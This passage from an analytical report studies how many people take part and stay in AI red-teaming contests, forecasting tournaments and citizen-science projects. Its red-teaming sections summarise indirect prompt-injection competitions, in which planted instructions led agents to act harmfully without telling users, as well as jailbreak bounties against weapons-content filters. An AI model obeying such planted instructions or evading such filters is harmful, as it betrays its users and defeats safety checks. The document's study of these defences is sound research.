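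Public contests can bring in many more people, though often for less time. In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Participants had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops, according to the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They tried as many of 21 challenges as they could, such as getting a model to make an arithmetic mistake or invent a place. The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

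The organisers also paid for the attendance of people who might not have come otherwise. About 220 participants were community college students or members of other groups that usually have little say in new technology.

The preliminary slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the following totals:

| Stage | Number | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,244 | |
| Conversations | 17,469 | 7.8 |
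| Conversations submitted for judging | 6,384 | 2.8 |
| Accepted as successful | 2,702 | 1.2 |

By these counts, the judges accepted 42.3% of submissions. The same slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39% and an average of 3.82 conversations per person. Neither figure matches the totals, and the slides include no explanation. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* gives 2,702 as the number of submissions, but in the slides it is the number accepted.

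The time limit probably kept any one person from dominating. The three winners had 58 accepted submissions between them, about 2% of the total. Judges accepted 81% of what the winners submitted, a much higher rate than for the other participants.

Participants didn't spread their effort evenly across the challenges. The most popular challenge, getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, attracted 2,350 conversations, while the least popular, showing that a model treated minority and majority groups inconsistently, attracted 191. Split equally among the eight models, that would have been about 294 conversations per model on the first challenge and 24 on the second. Even if each conversation came from a different person, the chance of finding a one-in-100 flaw in a particular model would be 95% for the credit card challenge and 21% for the one on unequal treatment. So the headcount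 for a whole event can greatly overstate how many people looked for any one kind of flaw.

The organisers changed the incentive the following year. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, in 2024 they asked for flaws that the model's documentation did not already cover and awarded a grand prize for the best single submission. Contestants therefore had less reason to produce many versions of a known attack.

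The DEF CON figures count only people who had already sat down at a laptop, but a ten-day online contest in September 2025 also recorded who signed up. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered, 217 (43%) solved at least one of the 11 challenges, and 72 (14%) solved all of them. Half of those who solved any challenge solved at least ten.

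Failure and attrition are hard to separate at the first stage of this contest, because Bozdemir and colleagues define an active player as someone who solved a challenge. A person who tried for a week without success therefore counts the same as one who never logged in. The two are easier to separate at the last and hardest challenge. Of the 217 active players, 74 solved it, 96 opened it but did not solve it, and 47 never opened it.

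The 47 had all solved fewer than ten challenges. Everyone who had solved ten or more tried the last one. Success and persistence clearly went together. Success may have encouraged people to continue, or the more skilled players may have been keener to begin with.

Some organisers use an open contest to choose a smaller team. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 online exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that any adult living in the United States could enter. It enrolled 457 people, who tried to get as many rule-breaking answers as possible. The organisers then picked the team for a later in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers.

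That second step was screening, and Kennedy and colleagues say the resulting team was still diverse in background, culture and discipline. But a score based on the number of violations favours people who can produce many quickly, so someone who found a single unusual flaw might not have made the top 30.

### Gray Swan's competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public red-teaming competitions on Gray Swan Arena, which is separate from the voting site Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI models acting as agents, meaning they could use tools and take actions. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

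The prizes totalled $171,800. Some rewarded the number of successful attacks or how quickly people found them, and others went to the first person to achieve a particular break. Rewards for quantity give skilled people a reason to continue after their first success, but also encourage them to reuse one successful idea many times. A prize for the first break is more likely to encourage people to look where nobody has succeeded.

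*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor competition with a $40,000 prize fund. Participants had to plant instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent did something harmful without telling its user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded.

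| Event | People | Attempts | Attempts per person | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red team, 2022 | 324 | 38,961 | 120 | about 35, by the attackers' own ratings |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 | 8 | 15 |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | about 900 | 3 |
| Gray Swan, reported in March 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | 3 |

The success rates don't measure progress in safety, because the events had different goals and judges. At DEF CON, an attempt was a whole conversation, and getting a model to give a wrong sum could count as a success.

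The averages per person also hide how concentrated the work was. In the competition reported in 2026, the 50 most active users, about 11% of participants, accounted for roughly 88% of attempts, and for the same share of submissions and successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for everyone else. The effective number of contributors was at most about 64, fewer than in Anthropic's smaller team of 2022.

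The top 50 had about the same share of attempts as of successes, so they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and led mainly because they made many more attempts. Dziemian and colleagues still describe the leading contributors as skilled, and that skill may have shown in what they found rather than in how often they succeeded. They also warn that a small number of these contributors had a disproportionate influence on the results.

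The strongest evidence for this comes from attacks that worked widely with only minor changes. The team grouped successful attacks with similar wording and found five clusters that each worked in at least three scenarios. The largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In four clusters, including the largest, a single person supplied every attack. Nine people contributed to the fifth.

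One of the project's 464 participants was behind the largest cluster, which revealed the most widespread weakness found in the competition. If that person had quit early, the competition might have missed it. Someone else might have found it later, since Dziemian and colleagues think participants may have drawn on techniques that were already well known.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that uneven participation did not make some models look safer than they were. Participants saw made-up model names that differed from person to person, so they couldn't single out a famous model. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher attack success rates.

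This is good evidence that the ranking of the models reflects real differences between them, but weaker evidence that the attackers found most of the flaws in any one model. By the earlier formula, 130 to 160 people would have a 73% to 80% chance of finding a flaw that one person in 100 would find, compared with 99% for all 464. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, withstood every attack in 24 of 37 scenarios, but people who could have broken it may not have tried some of those scenarios.

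The number of successful attacks on each model kept rising until the end, roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The organisers removed exact duplicates but counted near-copies separately, so some of this growth came from people reapplying the same idea. The total could keep rising long after people stopped finding new kinds of flaw.

### Bug bounties at Anthropic

A company testing a particular safeguard may prefer a smaller group that works for longer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic ran it to test filters meant to stop its model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people, and it counts 183 people as active on its web page about the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*.

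Some 45% of those invited became active. This is close to the 43% of registrants who solved a challenge in the online contest of September 2025, although the definitions differ.

Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours red teaming (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400), or about 26 hours per active participant. At DEF CON, 2,244 people would have spent 1,870 hours in total if each had completed one full session.

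The difference suits Anthropic's goal, which was to learn whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. The company gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000, depending on how many they got the model to answer. Nobody succeeded on all ten, even when an answer with half the detail of an unprotected model's would have counted. Because pay depended on success, participants earned nothing extra for repeating easy attacks, but they could also work for days and earn little or nothing.

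A public challenge the following February had a different outcome. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with a protected model in eight days. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

The larger crowd may not explain the result, because the bounty had tested a prototype that refused far more requests than later versions did. The result may have depended on the system, the people or the prizes. In both cases, very few participants came close. Without those few, a developer would have concluded that the safeguard was stronger than it was.

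Anthropic has tried to keep participants from one bug bounty programme to the next. When an invitation-only programme ended in May 2025, the company moved its participants straight into a new one for Claude Opus 4 and continued to accept applications (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Keeping participants preserves their experience with the safeguards, but new applicants are still important because people who have worked on the same filters for months may all overlook the same flaw.

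Some participants in a bounty may use their free access to a model for something other than red teaming. To account for this, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers a later version of the filters, counts red-teaming queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the filters.

This rule removes people who were chatting or doing their own work. It could also remove an exceptionally good attacker whose attempts the filters rarely caught, though this is probably uncommon because most attackers fail many times before they succeed. The counts of active people and queries therefore depend on how the organiser defines taking part, just as the Gini coefficient depends on who counts as a member of the pool.

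### From competition to benchmark

A successful attack can keep affecting AI development long after the person who made it has left. The DEF CON conversations became a dataset for researchers. The organisers' later report, which OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces in part, suggests that companies use the dataset as a benchmark, for example to measure how often a model refuses. The dataset doesn't identify which company's model produced each reply, which makes it less useful for comparing the original eight.

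Gray Swan turned its competitions into benchmarks more systematically:

1. Automated judges decided whether each submitted attack had succeeded.
2. For the 2025 benchmark, a stricter AI judge then checked the successful attacks again.
3. For each combination of model and scenario, the organisers took a sample of the successful attacks, up to a fixed limit. The limit was five for the 2025 challenge and nine for its successor.
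4. They ran the whole collection against every available model, including some that had not been in the competition.

The result was a benchmark of 4,700 attacks from the 2025 challenge and one of 2,679 from its successor.

The limit keeps the easiest targets from supplying most of the attacks. If attackers broke one model 400 times in a scenario and another 12 times, each combination of model and scenario would supply nine attacks. But the limit does not apply to individual attackers. If one person made 300 of the 400 successful attacks, a random sample of nine would include about seven of theirs. A future model's score could therefore depend heavily on the habits of a few early attackers.

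It also depends on which models those attackers broke. In the second benchmark, 344 attacks came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from those against Claude Opus 4.5. Those 44 were unusually effective, working 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

The most useful tests for a strong new model may therefore be the rarest. If a few of the people who can break the best-defended models stopped contributing, the benchmark could lose a large share of these tests while staying almost the same size.

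Dziemian and colleagues used the second benchmark to test Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that the newer model resists known attacks better, but it is weaker evidence about new ones, because no participant had a chance to adapt to that model.

Fixed collections also go out of date. Gray Swan gives participating companies the attacks that worked on their own models, which they can then train against. Dziemian and colleagues therefore planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and current models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Reflection AI, which develops openly available models, reports results from this competition for its model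 Beam and also entered it in a three-week public bug bounty with large prizes.

Attrition matters more when red teaming is repeated. A benchmark keeps the ideas of people who have left, but each new round needs people to attack new models. If the same 50 people return each time, later rounds will benefit from their experience, but they may keep searching in the same places. If they don't return, a fall in successful attacks could mean that the models have improved or that the best attackers have left. To tell the two apart, an organiser could ask some returning participants to attack an older model again in each round. If they still broke it as often as before, a lower success rate on the new models would more likely mean that the models had improved.

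People's attacks also help train automated attackers. Gray Swan tested Beam with Shade, an AI attacker trained partly on techniques used on Gray Swan Arena. Shade made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. It doesn't drop out as people do, and it can apply a known idea far more often than a person would. It succeeded in fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios. In the other areas, its individual attempts rarely worked, but it eventually succeeded in most scenarios.

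An automated attacker therefore reduces the need for people who repeat known methods. It may do less to replace someone with an unusual idea, because it has learned from what earlier attackers tried. Reflection AI still paid for 1,500 hours of human red teaming, 1,000 through Handshake and 500 through Mercor, and trained the model on the failures that earlier rounds revealed. The company reports the hours but not the number of people. Under the coverage formula, 15 specialists could miss flaws that 300 people would find in the same 1,500 hours, though each specialist would have more time for attacks that take days to develop.

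## Forecasting tournaments and the accuracy of those who stay

Forecasts, unlike contested preferences, eventually turn out right or wrong, so tournaments can test whether the people who keep contributing are better at the task. The longest records come from competitions that the US intelligence community has sponsored since 2011. Few of their paid forecasters quit mid-season. Many more made a single forecast on a question and never revised it, which can also distort the group's answer.

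### The Brier score

Tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probability of each possible outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't). Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a president will leave office by June, and so a 10% chance that the president will stay. If the president leaves, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If the president stays, it is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

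A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5. Forecasters have no reason to exaggerate, because they get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

Forecasters usually choose their own questions, and someone who picked only easy ones would look skilled. Researchers therefore often compare each person's score with other people's scores on the same question.

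### Recruitment and drop-off in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It was one of five university-based groups, each of which recruited its own forecasters and tried to produce the most accurate combined forecasts of world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two seasons, from September 2011 to April 2013.

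The project advertised through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. The resulting pool was 83% male, with an average age of 36, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Anyone who forecast on at least 25 questions received $150 at the end of the first season and $250 at the end of the second, however accurate they were. People who returned for the second season got another $100.

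Attrition was 7% in the first season and 3% in the second, very low compared with Zooniverse, where 73% of participants never came back on another day. The pay probably helped, and the two-hour tests would have put off many casual visitors before the count began.

Those rates cover only losses within a season. The project started its first season with 2,246 people and its second with 1,648, of whom 86% were returnees. So about 1,420 people came back, or 63% of the original pool. Some of the others dropped out, and the organisers did not invite back some who were willing to continue but had answered too few questions.

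The project randomly assigned people to different kinds of training and to working alone or in teams. Mellers and colleagues give one attrition rate per season, not one for each condition. Separate rates matter because random assignment makes groups comparable only at the start. If teamwork drove away weak forecasters, the remaining team members would look better even if teamwork had taught them nothing.

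Later work on training shows a sign of such an imbalance. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analysed four seasons and included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a season. For the first season, that left 152 people without training, 119 trained in probability and 113 trained in imagining scenarios. The project's conditions had started with 177 people on average. If these three groups started at about that size, the cut-off removed about 14% of the untrained group and about 35% of the trained groups.

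That would exaggerate the benefit of training if people who answer few questions tend to be weaker forecasters. But it can't explain the whole benefit, because the 2014 analysis covered nearly everyone in the first season's survey conditions and also found that trained people were more accurate.

### Whether staying makes people better

Forecasting skill lasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) ranked forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted about 15 each, and followed the best 100 and the worst 100 through the remaining questions. The two groups' accuracy stayed more than half a standard deviation apart, on average, for two years.

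This analysis included only the 743 people who took part in both seasons and made at least 30 predictions, so it can't show whether the people who left were worse forecasters. It does show that poor forecasters can persist, since the 100 worst early performers in this group all took part in the second season too.

A more direct test is to compare veterans with newcomers in the same season. Chang and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy from having taken part in an earlier season. If experience alone made people much better, or if mainly weak forecasters left, the veterans should have been clearly more accurate.

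The comparison is slightly unfair to veterans, because the project moved its best performers into separate teams after each season. But if skill follows a bell curve, removing the top 2% of a group lowers its average by only about 0.05 standard deviations. Even over several seasons, these removals would hide only a modest advantage for veterans.

Accuracy rose over the first three seasons. In the first month, forecasters were on average 59% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and were right 57% of the time. By the last month of the third season, both figures were about 76%, according to Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. They caution that this overall rise conceals important differences across questions. A crowd can also improve because its members change, so the trend doesn't show that individuals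 learned.

Some kinds of practice may be more useful than simply staying. In the first three seasons, Chang and colleagues found that people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, though the relationship was not significant in the fourth. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Returning to a question may teach people to weigh evidence better, in which case persistence causes skill.
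- Success may encourage people to return, in which case skill causes persistence.
- Knowledgeable, open-minded people may be both more accurate and more inclined to revise their views.

Part of the relationship is also automatic. Someone who updates near the deadline has more information than someone whose only forecast is three months old, and so will usually get a better score even if the two are equally skilled.

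Some evidence suggests that people who stayed learned from practice. The correlation between accuracy and scores on a pattern-recognition test fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. This fits a suggestion Mellers and colleagues had made beforehand, that practice might narrow the advantage of people with high test scores. Losing weak forecasters can't easily explain the change, because the sample included only people active in both seasons. But the later questions may have depended less on pattern recognition.

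### Assigned and optional training

The strongest evidence that forecasters can improve comes from training that the project assigned at random, so keen people could not choose to join the trained group. The training took less than an hour and covered habits such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues found that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% across four seasons.

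*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists completion of an optional training module among the ways to identify skilled forecasters, and credits the measure to Joseph and Atanasov (2019). Completion may be a useful signal even if the module teaches nothing, because careful people may be more likely to finish it.

Suppose people who complete a training module have an average Brier score of 0.30 and everyone else averages 0.40. If those who completed it had already averaged 0.33 on equally difficult questions beforehand, and the others had not changed, the module would account for 0.03 of the 0.10 gap. The remaining 0.07 would come from who chose to take it. An organiser who compared only the scores after the training would credit the module with more than three times its real effect.

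The same error can affect estimates of the effect of long service on contributors, because people who stay for a second year are also self-selected. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that the relationships they review are correlations, which are mainly useful to tournament organisers. An organiser can pick good forecasters without knowing why they are good, but a forecaster who wants to improve needs to know what causes accuracy.

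### Promotion to the elite teams

After the first season, the Good Judgment Project took the five best performers from each of its 12 conditions and put these 60 people, whom it called superforecasters, into five elite teams. If they had done well mainly by luck, their scores should have fallen back toward the average in the second season. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports no such decline for two years in a row.

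The second season's average Brier scores for questions open at least a month show the size of their lead:

| Group | Question's first week | Question's last week |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Regular teams, with training | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last week, so their lead came from more than keeping old forecasts up to date.

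Superforecasters also worked much harder than people in regular teams. On average, they answered 95 questions rather than 61, and made 7.8 forecasts per question rather than 1.6. Promotion may have caused some of this effort, since it gave them a flattering title and able, active teammates. In that case, skill led to recognition, which led to persistence. But they may have been unusually keen before their promotion.

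The project had no comparison group of equally good forecasters who stayed in ordinary teams. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) acknowledge this problem and propose to test how well superforecasters would have done without the label. An organiser could test this by promoting a random half of the top performers. If the other half updated their forecasts just as often, the effort would come from the people rather than the promotion.

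### Volunteers and paid workers in IARPA's next tournament

IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which began forecasting in 2018, lost far more people at the start. One of its research teams, SAGE, received 1,939 unpaid volunteers who had completed entry tests averaging 51 minutes. Only 559 (29%) ever made a forecast, and 326 (17%) made at least five.

Effort varied widely even among the 326 volunteers, who answered an average of 14 questions each, with a standard deviation of 26. Those two figures are enough to calculate the effective number of contributors, which is the number of people divided by 1 + (standard deviation / average)², or about 73 here.

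The 2019 season instead used 547 workers from Mechanical Turk, who had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session to be paid. They answered 55 questions on average, with a standard deviation of 24, so the effective number of forecasters was about 457. Pay and a fixed weekly task spread the work much more evenly, although the two seasons also differed in their questions and recruits.

Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts a person had already made best predicted future accuracy until 40 questions had resolved. After that, past accuracy was the better predictor. Among the paid workers, past accuracy was the better predictor as soon as it was available.

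One explanation is that how much volunteers do reflects their motivation, while paid workers do roughly what the contract requires. If so, activity was a sign of motivation and did not itself create skill. But paid workers' activity would then vary little, so it couldn't predict much about their accuracy, and the paid season doesn't rule out an effect of practice.

Test scores and background explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between volunteers and 11% of those between paid workers. Intelligence tests helped predict accuracy in both seasons. Education helped predict it among volunteers but not among paid workers, only 11% of whom had a bachelor's degree. Past performance predicted accuracy far better. Once 80 questions had resolved, a model that combined past performance with the tests and background explained 57% of the differences between volunteers.

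SAGE had entry-test scores for the 1,380 volunteers who never made a forecast, which could also help show whether ability affects who takes part. If these volunteers scored as well as the active group, ability would be a poor explanation for who started. If they scored lower, the active group would probably be better at forecasting than the sign-ups as a whole.

### Stale forecasts

When forecasters leave, their last forecasts usually remain, whereas labellers who leave only stop adding new judgments. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecast counted every day until the forecaster changed it or the question was settled. Outdated forecasts can therefore make the crowd's answer wrong, even if the people who left were just as skilled as those who stayed and would have reached the same view.

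Suppose ten people each give an event a 30% chance. News then arrives that makes 80% a reasonable estimate, but six of the ten have stopped visiting the site. The other four update to 80%. The simple average is now 50%, because the six old forecasts still count. If the event happens, that average has a Brier score of 0.50, compared with 0.08 for the four active people alone.

Forecasts can go out of date even if nobody leaves the tournament. In the project's first season, people made an average of only 1.5 forecasts per question, while questions stayed open for over three months on average. A person could forecast once on each of 25 questions as they opened, never revise them, and still collect the payment at the end of the season and count as a retained participant. The low attrition rate is therefore a poor measure of how many forecasts in the average were current.

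Mellers and colleagues attribute the project's worst errors of confidence to forecasters not updating their forecasts. When people gave an outcome a 100% chance, they were right about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open and about 90% of the time in the final fifth. However, some early forecasts were already reckless when people made them, and Moore and colleagues compare these to swinging for a home run. Reminders to update would therefore not have prevented every error.

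### Recency rules and performance weights

A recency rule removes the oldest forecasts from the average. One method that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe has three parts, which would work like this in the example:

1. Keep only the most recent 72% of forecasts. Of the ten, that means seven: the four new ones at 80% and three old ones at 30%. The average rises from 50% to 59%.
2. Give more weight to people who update a question often. If the four active people each count double, the average becomes 66%.
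3. Push the result away from 50%, because people who each know only part of the evidence tend to be too cautious as a group. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5, the value they use, turns 66% into 73%.

The final Brier score would be 0.14 if the event happened, much better than the simple average's 0.50. The same steps would worsen the score if the news were a false rumour and the six absent people had been right. An old forecast also isn't necessarily out of date. A platform can reduce the risk of treating a current forecast as outdated by letting people confirm their existing number, which distinguishes someone who still believes 30% from someone who has left.

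Performance weights give more influence to people who have been accurate before. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that better statistical methods, including adjustments for caution, improved the project's accuracy by 35% over a simple average. Training and more engaging ways of working each added about 10%. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for about 10% of the project's advantage over rival groups. These figures come from different comparisons and can't be added together, but retention seems to have contributed less to the project's success than the way it combined forecasts.

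In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, weighting people by their expected skill also produced more accurate forecasts than an unweighted average in both seasons. Most of the gain came from having some valid measure of skill, and more elaborate measures added little.

Organisers can't weight forecasters by past accuracy until questions resolve, and new arrivals have no record. Until then, organisers can use entry tests or activity instead. Once records build up, weighting by accuracy gives more influence to long-serving members who have proved accurate, while newcomers have to wait until they have a record. This deliberately concentrates influence, which is easier to justify when organisers can later check the favoured forecasters' judgments against the outcome.

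A forecaster can be worth keeping for the information they add to the group as well as for their own accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of 20 equally skilled forecasters, where 19 make the same forecast and one makes a very different one. The 19 may be repeating the same information, so the other forecaster could add more to the group than any one of them. A contribution score measures this by comparing the crowd's accuracy with and without each person. An organiser could use it to see which departures would most reduce the crowd's accuracy, but only after enough questions had resolved.

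### Long-range forecasts about AI

Forecasts about AI's long-term dangers lack most of these advantages, because nobody can score them for decades. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of global catastrophes, first alone and then in discussion with others. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

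Losing participants could make such a debate look more persuasive than it was. Suppose five of 11 experts put a risk at 1% and six put it at 10%, so the median is 10%. If two of the six find the discussions pointless and leave, the median drops to 1%, although nobody has changed their mind. To measure persuasion, researchers need to compare the first and last forecasts of the same people, and separately report the first forecasts of those who left.

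Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have resolved, including whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One question isn't enough to determine which group is better, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who earned their reputation on geopolitics will be equally accurate about AI.

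When outcomes are decades away, organisers can score people by how close their forecasts are to the group's consensus, one of the methods that Atanasov and Himmelstein review. This works if the consensus is sound, but if the dissenters have left, it will reward people for agreeing with those who remain.

Turnover among respondents can also make repeated surveys hard to interpret. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, surveys experts monthly over a planned three years. A trend in the answers could reflect new evidence about AI or a change in who replies. Analyzing only the people who answer every round would remove the effect of turnover, but they may respond to news differently from those who stopped.

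### The human baselines in ForecastBench

ForecastBench, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly gives AI models new questions about future events. Its original human baselines came from a July 2024 survey in which members of the public and superforecasters answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters had already been selected for accuracy over several years, so their results show what a highly screened group can do rather than people in general.

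In October 2025, the institute reported Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, adjusted for question difficulty. ForecastBench uses a scale from 0 to 1, so these figures must be doubled to compare them with the Good Judgment Project's. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to whether superforecasters are still ahead in late 2026.

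The people in the 2024 baseline never saw the questions that new models answer, so the difficulty adjustment has to estimate how they would have done. It can account for a set of questions being harder for everyone, but not for a change that affects people and models differently, such as a run of questions on a subject that superforecasters know unusually well. Asking a new sample of people to answer the same questions as the models, on the same dates, would avoid that problem. The organisers would also need to report how many of the people they invited took part, since a baseline of the keenest forecasters would set a different standard from one that included everyone invited.

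## Surveys, interviews and reporting on why contributors stay or leave

Most of the evidence on contributors' motives and satisfaction comes from people who stayed, because researchers have to ask contributors for their reasons and those still taking part are the easiest to reach.

### How a survey can miss the people who left

Suppose 1,000 people try a labelling project and 300 of them like the work. Of those 300, 60% stay, compared with 10% of the other 700. The organiser then surveys everyone still active. Half of the satisfied people answer, compared with one in five of the dissatisfied.

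| Stage | Like the work | Dislike the work | Share who like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried the project | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Still active | 180 | 70 | 72% |
| Answered the survey | 90 | 14 | 87% |

The organiser could truthfully report that 87% of respondents like the work, with a response rate of 42%, even though three quarters of the pool has left. Following up with people who ignored the survey would help only a little, because 72% would still say they like the work if all 250 active people answered.

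To get close to 30%, the organiser has to hear from some of the 750 who left. A random 75 might be enough if they all replied. About 12 (16%) would have liked the work, and weighting each group by its size gives 0.25 × 72% + 0.75 × 16% = 30%.

Questions about motives have the same problem. Even if 90% of the remaining volunteers want to help science, that may not be why they stayed. If 90% of those who left wanted to help science too, the motive explains why people joined but not why they continued.

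### Motives for joining and continuing

In *Scientists@Home*, Nov, Arazy and Anderson (2014) surveyed volunteers in three projects. Stardust@home volunteers search images from a NASA spacecraft for the tracks of interstellar dust. Members of the Citizen Weather Observer Program share readings from their home weather stations, and BOINC volunteers lend computing power.

| Project | Who received the invitation | Answers | Response rate |
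|---|---|---|---|
| Stardust@home | 513 people active in the previous three months | 139 | 27.1% |
| Citizen Weather Observer Program | Readers of the project's forum | 2,390 | 22.1% |
| BOINC | A random 4,954 people active in the previous three months | 1,843 | 37.2% |

More than 25,000 people had taken part in Stardust@home, so fewer than 0.6% of them answered.

Volunteers rated the importance of each motive from 1 to 7. Across the three projects, the average ratings were 6.26 for commitment to the project's goals, 5.88 for enjoyment, 4.56 for what friends and family would think, and 3.64 for reputation.

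Contributors rated commitment to the goals as their strongest motive, but enjoyment better predicted who planned to do more. The correlation with the intention to increase participation was between 0.41 and 0.47 for enjoyment, depending on the project, and between 0.20 and 0.26 for commitment to the goals. One likely reason is that almost everyone who answered cared about the goals, so their ratings varied too little to predict much. People who cared less may already have left the projects.

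Intending to do more is also different from doing it. Nov and colleagues used activity logs only to measure the quality of work at Stardust@home, for the 69 respondents who stayed active throughout the following year. Those more committed to the project's goals found a larger share of the real dust tracks (a correlation of 0.38), but those who enjoyed the work more did not. This is an early result from a small sample, but it suggests that making a task more fun could bring in more work without making it more accurate.

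The other 70 respondents could be just as informative. Comparing their motives with those of the 69 would test directly which motives predict continuing.

Surveying people earlier makes that kind of comparison easier. *Modeling intrinsic factors of inclusive engagement in citizen science* reports a survey of 540 people who had just finished an online course and could join a project to find trackers on websites. Only 170 joined. Because the survey came first, it also recorded the motives and backgrounds of the 370 who did not. It missed anyone who had abandoned the course.

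Yadav and Darlington (2016), in *Design Guidelines for the User-Centred Collaborative Citizen Science Platforms*, draw on earlier research to distinguish why people join citizen science projects from why they stay. In their account, people join because they want to help science, learn something or have fun. They continue if they get feedback and appreciation, can see what they are learning, and enjoy the project as much as they expected.

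### People who contribute a little and leave

In *Going Beyond Hooked Participants*, Fischer, Cho and Storksdieck (2021) studied a project whose participants had joined to contribute to NASA research. Some of those who dropped out had come for a particular data-collection event and saw no need to continue. Others doubted that their contributions were meaningful. A new event might bring back the first group, but the second would need to see how scientists had used their data.

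Eveleigh and colleagues at University College London studied the motives of volunteers in Old Weather, who transcribe weather records from ships' logbooks. The University of Sheffield's *Old Weather* page describes many people who contributed a little and a core who stayed active for years. Volunteers who spoke to researchers had a strong sense of social responsibility and wanted to help climate science. These motives may be typical of the core, but someone who transcribed a single page out of curiosity is less likely to agree to an interview.

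Everett and Geoghegan had a similar difficulty in a five-year study of public natural-history surveys. They asked about barriers to taking part, but their interviews and focus groups were with "willing participants", and their paper concentrates on amateur naturalists who were already engaged.

Organisers often rely on even less systematic evidence. *When Scientists Become Social Scientists* (Darch, 2018) describes how the Galaxy Zoo team learned about its volunteers. When the project began in July 2007, its website ranked the 25 people who had classified the most galaxies. By October, a place on the list required tens of thousands of classifications. The team worried that people who did less would think their work had no value and leave, so it removed the list.

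The team had learned of the problem through emails and forum posts from people who were still involved. When a team member asked forum users why they took part, more than 100 replied and none mentioned the ranking. That could mean few people cared about it, or that those it had discouraged had stopped reading the forum.

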